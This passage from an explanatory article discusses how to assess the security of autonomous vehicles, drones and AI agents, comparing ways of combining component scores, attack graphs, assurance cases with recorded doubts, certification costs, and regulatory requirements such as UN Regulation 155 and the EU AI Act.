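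Adding the scores hides weak spots. A drone with 100 points for hardware, 100 for algorithms and 20 for links scores 220, the same as one with 73, 73 and 74, even though the first might be much easier to cut off or hijack. Anderson and Mun leave better weights to future research, and their work does not cover hardware, software or network security.

Anderson and Mun's score also has a different purpose from a security rating. They wanted to know whether it could replace experience and make soldiers more willing to accept new machines. In a dissertation from the same project, Gallup, Housel and colleagues (2021) report an experiment with three systems. In high-risk scenarios, people couldn't develop trust without operational information about the system, whatever its level of automation. This supports giving users information, but the experiment didn't test whether the score was accurate.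 A misleading score might raise acceptance as much as an accurate one, and Anderson and Mun acknowledge that inaccurate information could have a significant effect.

### Four component scores, combined in different ways

Suppose a car has four components with scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20. Each score is the probability that the component withstands an attack. The three most obvious ways to combine them give very different results, because each assumes a different attacker:

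| Rule | Score | Attacker for whom the rule would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.76 | Picks one component at random, and breaking it is enough |
| Product | 0.17 | Attacks all four, breaking any one is enough, and the outcomes are independent |
| Minimum | 0.20 | Finds and attacks only the weakest component, and breaking it is enough |

None of these rules suits a system in which the attacker has to break through all four components. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.05³ × 0.80 = 0.0001, so the system's score would be 0.9999. A car with these four component scores could therefore be almost certain to be compromised or almost certain to withstand the attack, depending on how many components the attacker has to break through.

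The assumption that components fail independently is often the weakest. If the attacker tries all four components and needs to compromise only one, the probability of resisting could be from 0.05 to 0.20, depending on whether the components tend to fail together. Shared software would make them more likely to do so.

An attack graph replaces these general rules with the routes through a particular car. Suppose the weak component is the entertainment unit, and the others are a gateway, a brake controller and a radar. An attacker can reach the brakes by breaking the entertainment unit, then the gateway, then the brake controller, or by fooling the radar directly. The first route works with probability 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 and the second with probability 0.05. If the attacker tries both routes and they are independent, the car resists with probability

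(1 − 0.002) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

The weak entertainment unit hardly matters in this design, but the gateway's score of 0.95 may come from tests by attackers outside the car. If the gateway trusts the entertainment unit, an attacker who controls that unit might get past the gateway 90% of the time. If the brake controller accepts every command from the gateway, an attack by the first route succeeds with probability 0.80 × 0.90 × 1 = 0.72. The car then resists with probability 0.28 × 0.95, or about 0.27.

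These two cars have the same original four scores but different conditional probabilities, which testers can measure only by starting some attacks from inside the system.

### Why weights are hard to justify

Weights can make an average look more considered. If the weak component has weight *w* and the others share the rest equally, the weighted mean is

0.95 − 0.75*w*.

With a pass mark of 0.80, the car passes only if *w* is 0.20 or less. It fails with equal weights of 0.25, but a manufacturer could get it to pass with a plausible argument that the entertainment unit matters slightly less than the brakes.

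If an attacker picks one component, the correct weight for each component would be the probability that the attacker picks it. Engineers can't estimate these probabilities from past records because attackers may choose different targets once somebody fixes a flaw or publishes the scores. DiLuoffo and Michalson observe that an ad hoc choice of features or weights makes even a detailed numerical assessment fundamentally qualitative.

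The choice of rule also affects where a company spends money. Under equal weights, raising a strong component from 0.95 to 1.00 improves the mean as much as raising a weak one from 0.20 to 0.25. The product rises by 5% in the first case and 25% in the second. The minimum rises only if the company improves the weak component. A mean used as a sales target could therefore reward a company for improving components that are already strong.

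Composite scores are still useful for deciding which robots to inspect first. An owner with a fleet of 500 can use a minimum or a rough attack-graph score for this, because a mistake wastes only an inspection. Using the same score to approve a robot for a crowded street would require much better evidence for the score's assumptions.

### An assurance case for the braking car

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. It can include several numbers without having to combine them into one. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and records any reason to doubt that the evidence is enough.

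For the car that brakes on another car's warning, the main claim is the one set out earlier. On a dry motorway, the car brakes in time for a real emergency and makes no emergency stop otherwise, even if an attacker controls one nearby car with valid keys. A short case might look like this, with invented evidence:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| False warnings don't cause an emergency stop | No such stop in 300 fresh trials of the strongest attack found | The attacker can keep trying, and up to 1% per attempt could mean 63% over 100 attempts | Open |
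| The car still brakes for real emergencies | It braked in time in 300 matched runs | The attacker may also jam the radio | Answered by further runs in which the car braked on its own radar |
| A failed integrity check can't raise trust in the sender | Review of the trust formulas | One way of discounting raised it from 0.60 to 0.67 | Answered by a rule that the car never brakes on data from such a sender |
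| Cars on the road run the tested software | Attestation at start-up | It can't reveal a later change in memory | Open |

While two doubts remain, the evidence doesn't support the main claim. The developer can collect more evidence, change the car or make a narrower claim. For example, the car could brake at no more than 2 m/s² in response to a message alone, and make an emergency stop only when its radar confirms the danger. Repeated false warnings could then slow the car but not stop it abruptly, unless the attacker also fools the radar or changes the software that enforces the limit.

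Reviewers also have to check whether the smaller claims together cover the main one, because a list of well-supported claims can still leave out the way the system will actually fail. For instance, the table has no row for a car whose radar has failed.

Chance and colleagues describe two guides that help developers build such arguments. UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases for vehicles with no driver or supervisor. AMLAS sets out six stages for building a safety case for learned components, which developers work through as they build the components. Both guides concentrate on safety, so developers have to make sure the argument also covers deliberate attacks properly.

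### Bias, cost and comparison

People asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this confirmation bias a central criticism of safety cases. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. It was in place when a Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe and had left many hazards open or unclassified.

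One reply is to have a separate team try to prove the claim false. The recorded doubts help only if the developer doesn't choose all of them, because a developer could otherwise list only easy doubts and answer every one. In the braking example, the people who design the strongest attack should also be able to add doubts and keep them open.

Another serious objection is the money and time required. DiLuoffo and Michalson cite a 2006 briefing that put a level 4 Common Criteria evaluation at $175,000 to $750,000 and 7 to 24 months. Level 5 cost up to $2 million and took 24 to 48 months. These figures are old and cover product evaluations, not assurance cases, but they indicate how expensive and slow it is to have outsiders examine detailed evidence. The developer may release several updates before the outsiders finish.

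Developers can reduce the work by reusing arguments and test tools, and by writing claims precise enough for reviewers to find gaps quickly. They can also match the effort to the risk, as Chance and colleagues recommend. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with no camera or internet connection needs less scrutiny than a car.

Without a composite score, buyers can't rank products by a single number, but they can still compare the evidence for the same claim, such as the attack success rate in the same test or the time to recovery from the same attack. If one car is better at resisting false warnings and another recovers faster, the buyer has to decide which matters more. With a composite score, the people who choose the weights make that decision, often without the buyer noticing.

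### What the rules require

Regulators mostly require processes and evidence rather than trust scores. To sell a new type of vehicle under UN Regulation 155, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for at most three years, as well as approval for the vehicle type. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test whether the protections work. After approval, it must monitor attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation doesn't set a maximum attack success rate.

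ISO/SAE 21434 requires a "cybersecurity case", which is similar to the table above. It is an argument for the security of the vehicle system or component, supported by the documents that engineers produce during development. The standard applies risk values to individual threats and doesn't combine them into a score for the car.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also guard against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. The Act does not similarly require them to publish a security score, although it requires the European Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods.

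As of October 2026, these duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, but the EU must take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it adds rules on AI to those laws. A roadside computer that directs cars through a junction could fall under the Act itself, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI safety components in road traffic management.

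US work on AI agents is still at the stage of guidance and standards. In August 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed writing sets of security controls for AI systems, with separate sets for single agents and groups of agents. In February 2026 it started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes work on agents' security and identity. NIST doesn't regulate companies, and adopting a control such as restricting an agent's permissions doesn't require the agent to reach a particular score.

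Under this preference for process, a company can follow every step and still build a car that attackers beat easily, if its tests are weak and the authority accepts them. Regulators could reduce that risk without a composite score by requiring companies to report specific results, such as the worst attack success rate, the number of trials and what the attackers knew.

### When to assess again

An assessment applies to a particular version, task and attacker. DiLuoffo and Michalson criticise certification that treats a product as "once assessed, always assessed", since it can't take account of unexpected attacks. An evaluator should reopen the case when any of its assumptions changes:

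| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| An update to a sensor, model or driving program | Component tests, then attacks on the whole system |
| A published attack on a similar component | Feasibility ratings, attack graph and the strongest attack used in tests |
| A new tool or permission for an AI agent | Hijacking tests and the worst harm a hijacked agent could do |
| A new supplier or shared component | Integrity checks and assumptions about independent failures |
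| A new place or type of use | The claim itself, the baseline runs and the possible damage |
| Unexpected results in operation | Trust thresholds, detection and recovery |

The legal triggers are narrower. Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer must notify the approval authority of changes that affect the vehicle's cybersecurity performance or the required documents. The authority then decides whether the existing approval still covers the vehicle or further tests are needed. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

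A newly published attack can make the old evidence worthless, even though it doesn't count as a modification. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have a process for checking whether their protections still work against new threats. The AI Act will require providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and correct those that no longer comply.

An assurance case can limit how much work an update causes, because it records which claims depend on which evidence. If the supplier of the braking car's radar changes the radar software, the engineers have to reopen the claims about false warnings and real emergencies. Their review of how the car handles a failed integrity check may still stand. The 300 earlier attack trials count towards the new version only if the engineers can show that the change doesn't affect them, and otherwise the testers have to start the trials again.
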